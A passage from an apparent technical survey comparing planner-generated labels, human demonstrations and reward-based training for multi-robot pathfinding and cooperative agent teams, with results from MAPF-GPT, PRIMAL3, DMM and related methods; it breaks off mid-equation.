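In 2025, Andreychuk and colleagues took the smallest MAPF-GPT and trained it further on labels chosen to correct its own mistakes. Their procedure, delta data generation (DDG), has five steps:

1. Let the current policy attempt a new problem, and save the team's positions every 16 steps.
2. Run LaCAM\* for 2 seconds from each saved position to estimate the cost of finishing from there.
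3. Find the 16-step stretch over which this remaining cost rose the most. If it rose by more than 3, run LaCAM\* for 10 seconds from the start of that stretch.
4. Add the first 32 steps of the new plan to the training data.
5. Train for 1,000 updates, with one new example for every three old ones, and repeat.

Suppose the planner needs 40 more steps to finish from one saved position and 45 from the next. A competent team would have reduced the number to about 24 by then, so the robots must have got in each other's way. The new labels show how they could have avoided it.

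The resulting network, MAPF-GPT-DDG, has only 2 million parameters, but it clearly beat the 85-million-parameter MAPF-GPT on mazes and in the warehouse and matched it on random and city maps. The extra training took 77 hours on four GPUs, while the large network took 243 hours on four of the same kind. SCRIMP still had the best success rate in the warehouse, though it did much worse on mazes and random maps.

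To test whether the choice of labels mattered, the researchers continued training the same 2-million-parameter network in three ways: on the original data, with DAgger and with DDG. DDG did best. DAgger did worse than training longer on the original data, even though it also collects labels in situations the learner reaches.

Andreychuk and colleagues suspect that this is because stuck robots often need a sequence of correct moves to get free, while DAgger records only the first. If two robots meet in a corridor, one may have to back up for six steps. A label for the first step doesn't help much if the network has no good example of the second.

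The test does not rule out other explanations. Each call to the planner gave DAgger 32 labels, one per robot, and gave DDG up to 1,024. To keep DAgger's running time comparable, the researchers limited its planner to 2 seconds instead of 10, so its labels may also have been worse. DAgger also replans at every step, so one plan might send the left robot back and the next might send the right one back, which would give the network contradictory examples.

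Veerapaneni and colleagues tried a version of DAgger that stored longer sequences. They took 10 moments from each run of their network, had a planner solve the problem from each, and added the resulting paths to the data. This did not significantly help either, so longer sequences alone are not enough. DAgger's guarantee allows such failures because extra labels cannot close the imitation gap.

### Does scale matter, or the shield?

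Veerapaneni and colleagues had also set out to show that large-scale cloning produces a strong pathfinder. They used EECBS, a planner whose plans stay within a chosen factor of optimal, to solve problems with 20 to 1,000 robots on varied benchmark maps. This gave them 712,751 team situations with a label for every robot. They trained a small network that passes messages between nearby robots, but it performed poorly on most maps.

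The researchers then changed only the shield. The first shield stopped robots that were about to collide. With CS-PIBT as the shield, the same trained networks did far better than EPH, a recent pathfinder trained on reward. A network trained for 4 minutes on about a hundredth of the data now had about the same success rate as one trained on all of it, though the extra data still shortened routes on some maps. On one empty map, the shielded network managed larger teams than its teacher, EECBS, could solve in 2 minutes. A network can therefore outperform its teacher without any reward if something else repairs its mistakes.

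PIBT accounts for much of the result. A network that learned only to step towards the goal would behave exactly like PIBT when combined with this shield, and PIBT without any network did about as well as the trained network. The trained network's routes were longer than PIBT's, although its labels came from a planner whose routes were clearly shorter. Its most common failure was a robot that stopped at its goal and blocked another. The planner avoids this by sending the first robot in later, which requires looking many steps ahead.

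MAPF-GPT succeeded with large-scale cloning and no shield, which seems to contradict this. The amount of data probably doesn't explain the difference. If the average team in Veerapaneni and colleagues' data had 200 robots, the data contained about 140 million labels, close to the 150 million used to train the middle-sized MAPF-GPT.

The standard of comparison explains part of the difference in results. Andreychuk and colleagues measured success mainly against other learned pathfinders, on maps with up to 256 robots. Veerapaneni and colleagues also compared their network with modern planners and tested it at robot densities above 40%, so a network that did well in the first evaluation could still do poorly in the second.

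The networks and labels differed too. MAPF-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and Veerapaneni and colleagues say their negative result applies only to their own design. About half of their labels were waits, and they kept them all. Their network predicted about 89% of labels correctly, but if it got every wait right, it was right on only about 78% of the moves, and a shield can hide many such errors.

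So the two studies are compatible. Cloning can teach a suitable network to avoid most collisions, but a shield prevents them with fewer resources and leaves the network to learn what the shield cannot do.

### Expert help on top of reward

By early 2026, the strongest label-trained pathfinder was HMAGAT, described in *Pairwise is Not Enough* (Jain, Okumura and colleagues, 2026). Attention lets a network give each neighbour a weight, but the weights must add up to 1, so an important neighbour's weight can shrink as the number of neighbours grows. If the important neighbour has a raw score of 2 and the others have 0, it receives 71% of the weight when there are three others but only 27% when there are 20. HMAGAT reduces this dilution by gathering neighbours into groups before weighing them.

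HMAGAT outperformed the largest MAPF-GPT, although it has about 1 million parameters and learned from 21,000 problems, compared with 3.75 million problems for MAPF-GPT. Its training also included new labels for situations where the policy failed and a final stage of DDG. A small added module, trained on reward, adjusts how strongly each robot favours its likelier moves. At its strongest setting, the module changes the probabilities of two moves from 60–40 to roughly 69–31.

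PRIMAL3, which He and colleagues released in August 2026, starts from reward and adds labels. Training has these stages:

1. The robots learn from reward alone until they have basic skills.
2. LaCAM3, an optimised version of LaCAM\*, then plans from the team's current positions at every step. Robots that are undecided make the planner's move instead of their own.
3. Late in each episode, LaCAM3 makes one last plan, and all robots that haven't arrived follow it to the end.
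4. On the moves the planner supplied, an imitation loss is added to the reinforcement learning loss.

The system measures a robot's uncertainty by the entropy of its move probabilities, $-\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a)$, which is zero when one move has probability 1. A robot gets help when its entropy is above 0.464, the entropy of a policy that gives one move 90% and each of the other four 2.5%. For example, a robot that gives two moves 50% each has an entropy of 0.69, so it gets help. The system does not use the planner after training.

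On 32-by-32 maps with random obstacles, PRIMAL3 solved every problem with 50 robots and 92% with 300, more than HMAGAT in most settings. On mazes it solved 93.5% with 64 robots and about half with 128. HMAGAT did better than PRIMAL3 on mazes with 256 robots, but every learned method did badly there. PRIMAL3's robots sometimes took longer to finish, perhaps because they waited or detoured to let others pass.

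### How small errors sink large teams

He and colleagues then raised the number of robots from 1,000 to 10,000, enlarging the map to keep the density constant. PRIMAL3's success rate stayed between 95% and 99%, while HMAGAT's fell from 83.5% to 25%.

HMAGAT need not have become worse at steering each robot. If each robot independently fails with a small probability $\epsilon$, the success rate of a team of $N$ is

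$$\text{SR}_N = (1-\epsilon)^N \approx e^{-\epsilon N}$$

He and colleagues therefore look at the failure load, $\lambda_N = -\ln \text{SR}_N$, which in this model is about $\epsilon N$, so it is roughly proportional to team size. HMAGAT's failure load grew almost linearly, with a slope of about $1.46 \times 10^{-4}$, or one failure per 6,800 robots. PRIMAL3's stayed below 0.052, which at 10,000 robots is a risk of about 5 in a million per robot. The table shows the success rates that these two risks imply.

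| Robots | Risk of 146 in a million | Risk of 5 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.6% | 99.95% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 23% | 95% |
| 100,000 | under 0.0001% | 61% |

With 100 robots, the two policies would be hard to tell apart. PRIMAL3 successfully directed its record team of 100,000 robots in a single run, but a policy with a 61% chance of success would often do the same, so one success does not establish reliability at this size.

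Robots don't fail independently, since one that blocks a corridor stops the robots behind it. He et al. note that a straight line is consistent with constant risk per robot but does not prove it. The maps also grew with the teams, so each robot had farther to go.

### What the expert's help was worth

PRIMAL3 differs from HMAGAT in more than its training signal. For example, its robots also receive hand-designed information about bottlenecks and dead ends. The ablation is therefore more informative than a comparison of the two systems. In it, He and colleagues removed components and measured how much performance dropped on mazes with 64 robots.

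| Version of PRIMAL3 | Success rate | Failure load |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93.5% | 0.07 |
| Ordinary PIBT shield | 88.0% | 0.13 |
| No expert guidance, reward only | 77.0% | 0.26 |
| No communication graphs | 48.0% | 0.73 |
| No shortest-path features either | 23.5% | 1.45 |

The changes appear to be cumulative, because He and colleagues describe the result without guidance as a further drop from 88.0% and use the 77.0% version as the starting point for their tests of communication. If so, the expert's guidance accounts for the 11 points between 88.0% and 77.0%, and the 16.5 points between 93.5% and 77.0% also include the effect of the better shield. Removing the guidance about doubled the failure rate.

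Even those 11 points are not due only to labels. During training, the planner also took control of undecided robots, so the policy experienced successful endings it might not have reached alone. This helps with exploration, which is a separate benefit from being shown the right move.

Communication mattered more than the expert. Removing both communication graphs lowered performance by 29 points. One setting in those graphs, which controls how much weight a robot gives to conflicts farther along its route, was nearly as important. When it was zero, so that only immediate conflicts counted, the otherwise complete system solved at most 68% of the mazes.

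### Changing one thing at a time

*Decentralized Master-Mind* (Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows the effect of adding reward to labels more clearly. The paper starts from a weakness of LC-MAPF, whose robots still draw their moves independently and so can mix two good solutions. In one test, two robots met in a one-lane corridor with a single side pocket, and the training data included examples of each robot stepping aside for the other. The robots chose compatible moves only about half the time.

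In the new system, DMM, each robot starts with random preferences among its moves and sends them to its neighbours. In each of four rounds, it draws a tentative move based on the messages it has received, shifts its preferences towards that move and sends out the result. One robot's random choice can therefore influence a neighbour's before either moves. DMM chose a compatible pair of moves 94.8% of the time, and 99.9% with twelve rounds at run time.

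This worked only because the researchers kept replacing 80% of the tentative moves in the rounds with the expert's during training. When they phased this out, the robots went back to choosing compatible moves about half the time, even though the labels were the same.

DMM first trained on labels alone. The researchers then fine-tuned it on a team reward that penalised blocked moves and time away from the goal. They ran groups of 24 attempts at the same problem and compared each attempt with the rest of its group, so they didn't need a critic. A penalty kept the policy close to its label-trained version.

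Fine-tuning generally raised the success rate, especially for larger teams, and shortened routes for both network sizes tested. Fine-tuning the larger network took 56 hours of processor time, on top of 273 hours for the labels. With 256 robots on city maps, the fine-tuned network solved 92% of problems and LC-MAPF solved 81%, but DMM's rounds of tentative moves also contributed to this gap.

The table lists what differs in each of the main comparisons.

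| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| DMM before and after fine-tuning | added reward, with some extra training |
| PRIMAL3 with and without its expert | added labels, and the planner's control in training |
| DDG, DAgger and longer training | which labels, and the planner's time limit |
| Veerapaneni and colleagues' network with two shields | the shield |
| DMM and LC-MAPF, both on labels alone | how robots settle on a move |
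| MAPF-GPT against SCRIMP and DCC | signal, network, communication and training maps |
| PRIMAL3 against HMAGAT | signal, network, map features and shield |

Only the first two studies isolate the effect of the training signal reasonably well, and both found that adding the missing signal helped. None of the studies repeated the lever-game comparison of Sukhbaatar and colleagues by training the same pathfinder once on labels alone and once on reward alone. Jain and colleagues justify their choice of labels partly by saying that imitation consistently outperforms reinforcement learning in pathfinding. The studies they cite compare whole systems, so their claim is consistent with published results, but those results do not establish that labels caused the difference.

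### Where planners still win

Until recently, no learned pathfinder matched central planners. In He and colleagues' tests, the planner LNS2 solved every problem on random maps at all team sizes, and planners still solved mazes that were too crowded for learned policies. Veerapaneni and colleagues left LaCAM\* out of their graphs because it had solved every problem on their maps in under a minute. The planners in both studies had access to the whole map, and He and colleagues gave them 30 seconds per problem.

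DMM has narrowed this advantage. Vyaltsev and colleagues tested it on 1,600 benchmark problems from 32 maps, each with the largest available team, up to 8,000 robots. The planners had 10 minutes per problem, and the learned policies had 5,000 steps.

| Solver | Type | Problems solved | Median running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMM, 3 million parameters | learned, with shield | 1,598 | 8.3 s |
| DMM, 0.8 million parameters | learned, with shield | 1,593 | 2.3 s |
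| HMAGAT | learned, with shield | 1,576 | 48.1 s |
| LG-LaCAM | planner | 1,569 | 5.6 s |
| LaGAT | planner guided by a network | 1,543 | 2.9 s |
| MAPF-LNS2 | planner | 1,411 | 8.4 s |

DMM's routes were also good. The larger version's total travel time averaged 1.8% above the best that any of the six solvers found for the same problem. LG-LaCAM averaged 21% above the best because it found very long routes on some mazes and maps with narrow corridors, though its median was 0.3%.

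All three learned solvers used CS-PIBT, plus a rule that stops the team from returning to an earlier arrangement. Vyaltsev and colleagues count both as central control because they use every robot's position, though Veerapaneni and colleagues consider PIBT decentralised because only robots in conflict need to communicate. The result therefore shows that a learned policy combined with some planning can beat a pure planner, but it doesn't show that independent robots can. HMAGAT scored high here but had solved only a quarter of He and colleagues' problems with 10,000 robots, so performance depends heavily on the test.

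The researchers also compared DMM with PIBT alone, a comparison Veerapaneni and colleagues had asked for. On mazes with 131,072 to 1,048,576 robots, DMM with the shield brought every robot to its goal in all 16 runs. PIBT alone never did, and with a million robots it left 11% short of their goals. Unlike the network of Veerapaneni and colleagues, DMM had learned something that its shield did not already provide. The million-robot runs took more than four hours on average.

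LaCAM is guaranteed to find a solution if one exists and it has enough time. Learned policies have no such guarantee, and benchmarks don't measure this difference. Learned pathfinders are also limited by the planner that produces their training data. LaCAM failed on about 3% of the problems meant for MAPF-GPT's training, mostly those with the most robots, because they were impossible or too hard to solve in 10 seconds. The hard ones therefore produced no labels, although they were the problems for which a learner most needed examples.

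## When labelled solutions cannot be had

Pathfinding researchers could train on a billion labels because a planner produced them using little more than processor time. Most team tasks have no such planner, and a person giving demonstrations with a joystick is a poor substitute when the team has more than one robot. Even where demonstrations exist, nobody may know which are good.

### No solver is good enough

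Ideally, labels would come from a program that works out the best joint policy. Bernstein and colleagues showed how hard that is by proving that, with two or more agents, it is NEXP-complete to decide whether any joint policy for a given Dec-POMDP can reach a target score over a given number of steps. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be exponentially long and can be checked in exponential time. A NEXP-complete problem is as hard as any in that class.

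So no algorithm can answer every case in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An exact algorithm will probably need doubly exponential time in the worst case. The result holds for three or more agents even if their combined observations reveal the full state.

To see the scale, suppose two agents each have two possible observations and two actions. A policy must name an action for every sequence of observations, and over $T$ steps there are $2^{T+1}-2$ of those. The number of joint policies is therefore

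$$\left(2^{\,2^{T+1}-2}\right)^2$$

That is about 268 million for three steps and $2 \times 10^{37}$ for five. For ten steps, the number has 1,232 digits.

A single agent with a partial view faces a similarly large count, but it can summarise everything it has seen as a belief state, which is a probability for each possible state of the world, and plan from there. Teammates who have seen different things have no common belief state, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* attributes the extra difficulty of team problems to this.

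Bernstein and colleagues' proof uses a tiling puzzle, in which the goal is to fill a huge grid so that neighbouring tiles match. Their task picks two cells at random and shows one to each agent, who then names a tile for it. The team loses a point if the two answers could not belong to the same valid tiling, for example because the cells are neighbours and the tiles do not match. Since neither agent knows the other's cell, they can be sure of losing nothing only if both have memorised the same complete tiling. On a grid 1,024 cells wide, the episode lasts about 40 steps, but the agents need answers for more than a million cells.

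If agents could share every observation without penalty, the problem would be no harder than that of a single agent with a partial view. Communication doesn't always help this much. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that it left the worst-case difficulty unchanged in every class they studied, though some classes were much easier to begin with. For tasks where the team has to reach a goal and one agent's moves and observations do not affect another's, they gave algorithms that solve useful cases optimally in polynomial time.

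Pathfinding planners avoid the barrier by solving an easier problem. They see every robot, so they don't have to allow for private observations, and they settle for a good plan instead of the best one. Finding the best plan is still NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case, but finding a good one takes little computation. Okumura (2023), in *Improving LaCAM for Scalable Eventually Optimal Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, reports that LaCAM\* solved 99% of benchmark problems, with up to a thousand robots, within ten seconds on a desktop computer. The drawback is the imitation gap, because agents trained to copy these plans may not see everything the planner saw.

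Where no planner exists, researchers often train the expert on reward, so reinforcement learning has to solve the task before there are any labels. A simulator can score any policy by running it, even when the best policy is unknown. Running 1,000 episodes gives an estimate of the success rate with a standard error of at most about 1.6 percentage points. The complexity result applies to reinforcement learning too, so training on reward can improve a policy but is not guaranteed to find the best one.

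### One person and several robots

A person can often demonstrate a task that no program can solve, but teams usually need one person per robot. Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025), in *R2BC*, studied what a single person can do. Their method, Round-Robin Behaviour Cloning, works as follows:

1. Start with an untrained policy for each robot.
2. Let the person steer robot 1 for an episode while the others follow their current policies.
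3. Store what robot 1 observed and what the person made it do, as training data for robot 1 only.
4. Do the same for robot 2, and so on through the team.
5. At regular intervals, retrain every robot's policy on its own data, then continue.

Because the teammates make real mistakes, the person also ends up showing how to avoid a collision or rescue a badly placed load.

Mattson and colleagues compared R2BC with joint cloning, in which one central network learns from demonstrations of the whole team acting at once. In simulation, a policy trained on reward provided the demonstrations. On four tasks with two or three robots, R2BC matched or beat joint cloning, although the joint demonstrations were close to optimal. R2BC also did about as well as DAgger with an expert that could correct the whole team.

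Part of that advantage did not come from taking turns. When Mattson and colleagues used the same joint demonstrations to train a separate network for each robot, results improved substantially on two of the four tasks. Practising beside learning teammates also helped, as results became unreliable if the other robots stood still or moved at random during the demonstrations.

The researchers themselves then gave 240 demonstrations per method and task, using game controllers in a simulator. They transferred the resulting policies to three small wheeled robots. For joint cloning, the demonstrator had to steer all three robots at once and sometimes used two controllers to do so. The table shows how many times higher R2BC's average score was. A supervisor could take over a stuck robot for three seconds at a time.

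| Task | No interventions | One intervention | Two interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving to separate goals | 3.25 | 3.92 | 3.36 |
| Pushing a block together | 5.9 | 5.84 | 3.16 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the first, where results varied widely. Each average covers only five starting positions, and the researchers knew which method they were demonstrating for. Still, each joint demonstration labelled three robots' actions and each R2BC demonstration only one robot's, so R2BC probably got its better results with about a third as many labels.

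R2BC removes the need for three coordinated operators, but it does not save human time per label. Three people steering one robot each for 80 episodes would put in the same 240 person-episodes as one person steering each robot in turn. For a team of 100 different robots, the total human time would still be prohibitive, although identical robots could share one policy and its data.

### Demonstrations by one agent alone

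Demonstrations are even easier to collect if the other robots are absent. In *Beyond Joint Demonstrations* (Yu, Mishra and colleagues, 2024), each agent has demonstrations of its own part of the task, with no teammates present. These can be reused when the team grows, but they contain no examples of cooperation. Two agents that have each learned to cross a narrow passage alone may well collide in it.

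Their method, PegMARL, therefore trains on the team reward $r$ and uses the demonstrations only to add a bonus for each agent:

$$\hat r_i = r - \eta\,\bar D_i(s_i, a_i, s_i')\,\ln\bigl(1 - D_i(s_i, a_i)\bigr)$$

Here $s_i$ is the agent's own situation, $a_i$ its action, $s_i'$ the situation that follows and $\eta$ the weight of the bonus. The network $D_i$ estimates how likely the action is to have come from a demonstration, and $\bar D_i$ estimates this for the action together with its result.

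Suppose a demonstrated step to the right has $D_i = 0.9$, and $\eta$ is 1. If the cell is free, the agent moves as in the demonstration, $\bar D_i$ might be 0.9, and the bonus is 2.07. If a teammate is in the way, the agent stays put, $\bar D_i$ might be only 0.1, and the bonus is 0.23, so the agent has little reason to keep pushing against its teammate.

Yu and colleagues tested this on a grid where agents had to swap positions around a lava pond. Training on reward alone produced no meaningful behaviour, and pure imitation led to frequent collisions. PegMARL learned the task, even with more agents and with demonstrations that earned only about half the best score. In another task, one agent had to stand on a square to hold a door open for the other. Pure imitation failed even on the easy version because no demonstration showed an agent staying on the square.

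The demonstrations shorten each agent's search for its own part, so the reward has to teach only the coordination. This requires a task whose parts can be done separately. Yu and colleagues expect difficulties when several agents must lift and carry an object together, because no agent can demonstrate the lift alone. Their solo demonstrations came from agents trained on reward in simplified versions of the tasks, so the experiments don't test how well people would provide such demonstrations.

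### Demonstrations of unknown quality

Old logs are a tempting source of labels, but cloning them copies the bad episodes along with the good. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *MisoDICE*, built a test case from StarCraft battles by shuffling 200 expert episodes with 1,000 poor ones and removing the quality labels. Their method has two stages. The first finds the good episodes:

1. Draw 2,000 pairs of episodes, and ask the language model GPT-4o which episode in each pair shows better play, given details such as health, positions and losses.
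2. Train a value model on these judgements and derive from it a reward for every step.
3. Rank all the episodes by total reward and treat the top ones as expert data.

The second stage clones the whole collection but gives each joint action a weight

$$w = \exp\!\left(\frac{A}{1+\alpha} - 1\right)$$

where $A$ is high if the joint action is typical of the selected episodes and leads to situations like theirs, and $\alpha$ controls how much the rest of the data counts. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a joint action with $A = 1$ counts about seven times as much as one with $A = -1$. All agents share this weight, so one agent's good move can lose influence because a teammate blundered at the same moment.

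The table gives average scores for four battles. The middle columns show scores for plain cloning on the selected episodes alone, and on an equally weighted mixture of the selected episodes and the whole collection.

| Battle | Clone everything | Selected episodes only | Equal mixture | MisoDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units against 64 | 8.5 | 12.6 | 9.7 | 16.4 |
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 11.7 | 12.4 |
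| Terran, 10 against 10 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 9.1 |
| Zerg, 20 against 23 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 7.9 | 9.5 |

In the last two battles, discarding the supposedly poor episodes made almost no difference to plain cloning, since doing so removes bad labels but also leaves far fewer examples. Results were generally best when the method selected about 200 episodes, the number of expert episodes the researchers had mixed in. Nobody would know that number with real logs, although performance did not depend very strongly on how many episodes were selected. The language model also could not usefully judge simulated robot bodies, so Bui and colleagues replaced it there with a rule that had access to quality information.

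Capable players can still give poor demonstrations as a team. *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2022) gives an example in which Alice and a robot called Rob have to carry boxes that neither can lift alone. Alice walks to one box while Rob goes to another. Each move makes sense given what that player intends, but their intentions conflict.

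Seo and Unhelkar's method, BTIL, learns a policy for each team member that depends on the member's intention, which may change during the task. Annotating intentions takes a lot of work, so people label them in only some of the demonstrations and the method infers the rest. BTIL learned team behaviour from small data sets better than plain cloning did. Because it learns what each member does for each intention, it might also be possible to correct the teamwork by giving both agents the same intention, such as the same target box. Copying the recorded moves does not allow this.

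### Easy to check or easy to show

For some tasks, success is easy to recognise but no one can demonstrate it reliably. In a simulated task used by Zhang and colleagues, three agents lift a beam with a package balanced on top. The team earns a reward of 1 if the package reaches its goal, and the episode ends if anything touches the floor. The researchers' best demonstrator, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded in only 37% of episodes.

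A reward is easy to define here, but MADDPG, which learns from reward alone, still had a success rate of about 0.1% after 6.75 million steps. Untrained agents drop the package almost immediately, so they rarely receive a reward. MADDPG improved steadily on an easier task, where three agents had to find large goal regions. Zhang and colleagues used imperfect demonstrations to get the beam-lifting team started.

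The opposite problem is behaviour that people can show but struggle to score. Bui and colleagues point out that StarCraft agents can raise their scores by attacking as much as possible while neglecting their health, their positions and each other. A higher-scoring episode may therefore show worse teamwork, and a team trained on that score would learn to attack too much. Labels avoid this problem because nobody has to put a value on good teamwork. The professional footballers' defending and the Hanabi players' conventions are similar cases.

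### What a label and a reward cost

Andreychuk and colleagues used a planner to produce MAPF-GPT's billion labels, at an average of about 0.04 seconds of one processor thread per label. The smallest version of the network used 40 million labels, equivalent to about four hours of planning on two workstations, and trained for 12 hours on one graphics processor. Once a good planner exists, producing labels can therefore take less time than training on them.

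Human labels are harder to get because a person's time is scarcer than a processor's. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a person demonstrated 24 episodes of a task where two agents steer a ball through a narrow corridor, producing 4,800 steps of data. If the simulator ran at ten steps per second, that is eight minutes of steering, or 0.1 seconds per label. If each of the 240 demonstrations for R2BC lasted as long as the robot trials, they would have taken six hours for the driving task and two for the block task.

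Reward samples take less time to collect in a fast simulator than on real robots. In the benchmark by Papadopoulos and colleagues, MAPPO trained on the warehouse tasks for 40 million steps at roughly 0.001 seconds per step, including the learning. Real robots taking ten steps per second would need 46 days of non-stop driving to collect as many steps, plus time to reset after each episode.

| Source | Time per sample | What the sample contains |
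|---|---|---|
| Planner (LaCAM) | 0.04 s of one processor thread | the right move for one robot |
| Person with a gamepad | 0.1 s of human time | the right move for one robot, if the person is skilled |
| Warehouse simulator | 0.001 s of computer time | a score for one joint move, usually zero |
| Real robots | 0.1 s of the whole team's time | a score for one joint move |

Using the samples that are easiest to collect does not necessarily reduce the total work of training a team. On the corridor task, the policies cloned from those 4,800 human steps got 44% of the way from the worst possible score to a scripted expert's, although only 13 of the 24 demonstrations had reached the goal. MADDPG, trained with reward alone for many more steps, did not reach the goal in any of its five runs.

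These figures also exclude setup work. For a task the team will perform only a few times, writing the planner, or building the simulator and designing the reward, may take more effort than a day of demonstrations. The table shows what is still usable when good labels for the whole team are missing, or when the reward is the weaker signal.

| Condition | Labelled solutions | Team reward |
|---|---|---|
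| No program can find the best joint policy | usable if a planner that sees more can find good solutions | usable if the task can run in a simulator |
| One person cannot steer the whole team | usable one robot at a time, beside learning teammates | usable if someone can define it, but not required |
| Demonstrations show agents working alone | usable for each agent's own part | needed to teach cooperation |
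| Demonstrations are of unknown quality | usable after ranking or reweighting | not required if a judge can compare episodes |
| Success is easy to check, but the steps are unknown | missing, or too weak to copy alone | usable if the team sometimes succeeds by chance |
| Good behaviour is easy to show, but hard to score | usable | likely to reward the wrong behaviour |

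## Using labels and reward together

Several of the strongest teams so far learned from both labels and reward. PRIMAL3 added a planner's moves to reward training, and MAGPO kept a central teacher close to its students. Labels can bring a team to its first success, and training on reward can then help it outperform the expert. This works only if training preserves what the team learned from the labels for long enough, and stops enforcing it once the team can do better.

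### Five ways to combine the signals

The simplest combination is to clone an expert and then train the same network further on reward. Patil (2026) did this in *Distributed Dexterous Manipulation with Spatially Conditioned Multi-Agent Transformers*, with 64 small, soft robots that push objects around together. One person can't steer 64 robots, so a hand-written program supplied the labels. It told each robot near the object to push its part of the edge straight towards where that part should end up. After further training on reward, the cloned network did better than both cloning alone and the same network trained on reward from scratch.

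The reward also taught something the labels could not. The program always used every robot within reach, so no label ever showed a robot staying out of the way. Patil added a penalty for each robot in use, and the fine-tuned policy learned to manage with about 65% fewer. On the real robots it kept objects within about 1.5 cm of their path on average. (One central network controlled all 64, so this was not decentralised execution.)

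Pretraining uses the labels once, but other methods keep using them. Researchers can put the demonstrations, with their rewards, into the store of past experience that many reinforcement learning algorithms learn from, so that the critic trains on successes even if the team has had none.

Another option is to add a cloning loss to the reinforcement learning objective. Suppose a robot chooses a speed $a$, the best speed is 1, and the expert drives at 0.4. If the robot loses $(a-1)^2$ in reward and $\lambda(a-0.4)^2$ for differing from the expert, it settles at

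$$a = \frac{1 + 0.4\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ that is 0.7, so a permanent cloning loss keeps the robot below its best speed. The usual remedy is to reduce $\lambda$ to zero on a fixed schedule, regardless of how much the team has learned. A Q-filter instead applies the cloning loss only where the critic assigns a higher value to the expert's action than to the learner's. At a speed of 0.5 the robot already does better than the expert, so the loss switches off and the robot can reach 1.

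Training can also use the expert by adding a reward bonus for behaving like it, or by letting a policy cloned from it keep helping to choose actions during training. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) lists a related method for single agents, in which a second network learns corrections to a fixed pretrained policy.

| Combination | Protects against | Remaining risk |
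|---|---|---|
| Cloning first, then reward | never reaching a first success | training on reward erases the cloned skill |
| Demonstrations in the stored experience | a critic that has never seen a success | the agents can't reproduce the recorded successes |
| Cloning loss that fades | losing the cloned skill early on | the loss fades too soon or too late |
| Reward for resembling the expert | long periods without any reward | a lasting pull towards the expert's level |
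| Cloned policy active during training | no successes in the situations the team actually reaches | the critic picks the wrong policy's action |

### Rewarding resemblance to the expert

PegMARL gave agents a bonus for following solo demonstrations. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2023), in *DM2*, instead used recordings of whole teams. In their method each agent trains separately, with no centralised critic and no shared network. Each agent $i$ has a second network, the discriminator $D_i$, which estimates the probability that an observation $o_i$ came from the learner and not from the matching expert. The agent's reward is

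$$r_i = r_{\text{team}} - c\,\ln D_i(o_i)$$

where $c$ sets the weight of the bonus. An observation that is 90% likely to be the learner's earns a bonus of $0.11c$, and one that could equally be the expert's earns $0.69c$. The recordings held only observations, without actions, so they contained less than labelled solutions do. The agent has to find out by trial and error which actions lead to expert-like situations.

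The agents' recordings have to be compatible. Suppose two agents move among four tiles that hold one agent each, and each agent's recordings always show it standing on tile A. Both agents would then try to occupy tile A, and at least one would fail. Recordings of experts who trained together avoid this, because the experts behaved that way at the same time.

Wang and colleagues proved that in fully observable tasks, agents that take turns improving their own resemblance to the experts converge, under further conditions, to the experts' joint policy. Adding the team reward does not disturb this solution if the experts were at an equilibrium, because an agent that deviates alone can raise neither its resemblance nor the team reward. The experts' solution need not be the best one, though, since experts who always played (b, b) in the climbing game would also be at an equilibrium.

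The researchers tested DM2 on three StarCraft battles with five runs of 10 million steps each. It learned much faster than independent agents trained on the team reward alone, and it surpassed its demonstrators, which were agents of that kind recorded partway through training. However, QMIX and a version of MAPPO with memory learned faster still without any demonstrations, because their critics could use the whole state in training. The recordings therefore only partly replaced centralised training.

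The quality of the demonstrators made little difference. Agents learned faster from experts who had trained together than from individually competent experts taken from different teams, even when the experts from different teams played in the same recorded games. Experts from one team worked about equally well whether or not they played together in the recordings. The recordings seem to have helped mainly by pointing all the agents towards the same convention.

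### Keeping the cloned policy active

Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (IBMARL), which Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026, begins with one cloned policy per agent. These come from the round-robin method of Mattson and colleagues, in which a person steers one robot at a time. IBMARL then freezes the cloned policies and trains a new policy for each agent on the team reward. Each step works as follows:

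1. Every agent gets two proposed actions, one from its cloned policy and one from its new policy, both with a little random noise.
2. The method forms every combination of these proposals. With $N$ agents there are $2^N$, so three agents have eight.
3. Critics that see all observations and actions score each combination. Each agent has three critics. The method draws two at random, keeps the lower of their estimates, and adds the results over the agents.
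4. The team carries out one combination, which the method draws at random with a strong preference for high scores. A combination that scores 0.40 is 2.7 times as likely as one that scores 0.35.
5. The critics learn from the outcome and from the stored demonstrations. Their estimates of future reward assume that the same choice between proposals will be available at the next step.

One agent in a team can follow the cloned policy while another follows the new policy. Some of the resulting combinations differ only in one agent's action, so comparing their scores also gives an estimate of how much that agent contributes. COMA's counterfactual baseline serves a similar purpose.

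At run time the critics are not available, so each new policy must work alone. Ordinary policy updates only adjust an action towards slightly better ones nearby, and they may never reach a cloned action that is better but far away. IBMARL therefore adds a penalty for differing from the cloned policy. With $\pi$ for the new policies and $\mu$ for the cloned ones, the loss is

$$-Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{o}, \pi(\mathbf{o})) + \alpha\,\hat Q\; g(\mathbf{o})\,\lVert \pi(\mathbf{o}) - \mu(\mathbf{o}) \rVert^2$$

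$$g(\mathbf{o}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{Q(\mathbf{o}, \mu(\mathbf{o})) - Q(\mathbf{o}, \pi(\mathbf{o}))}{\beta_g}\right)$$

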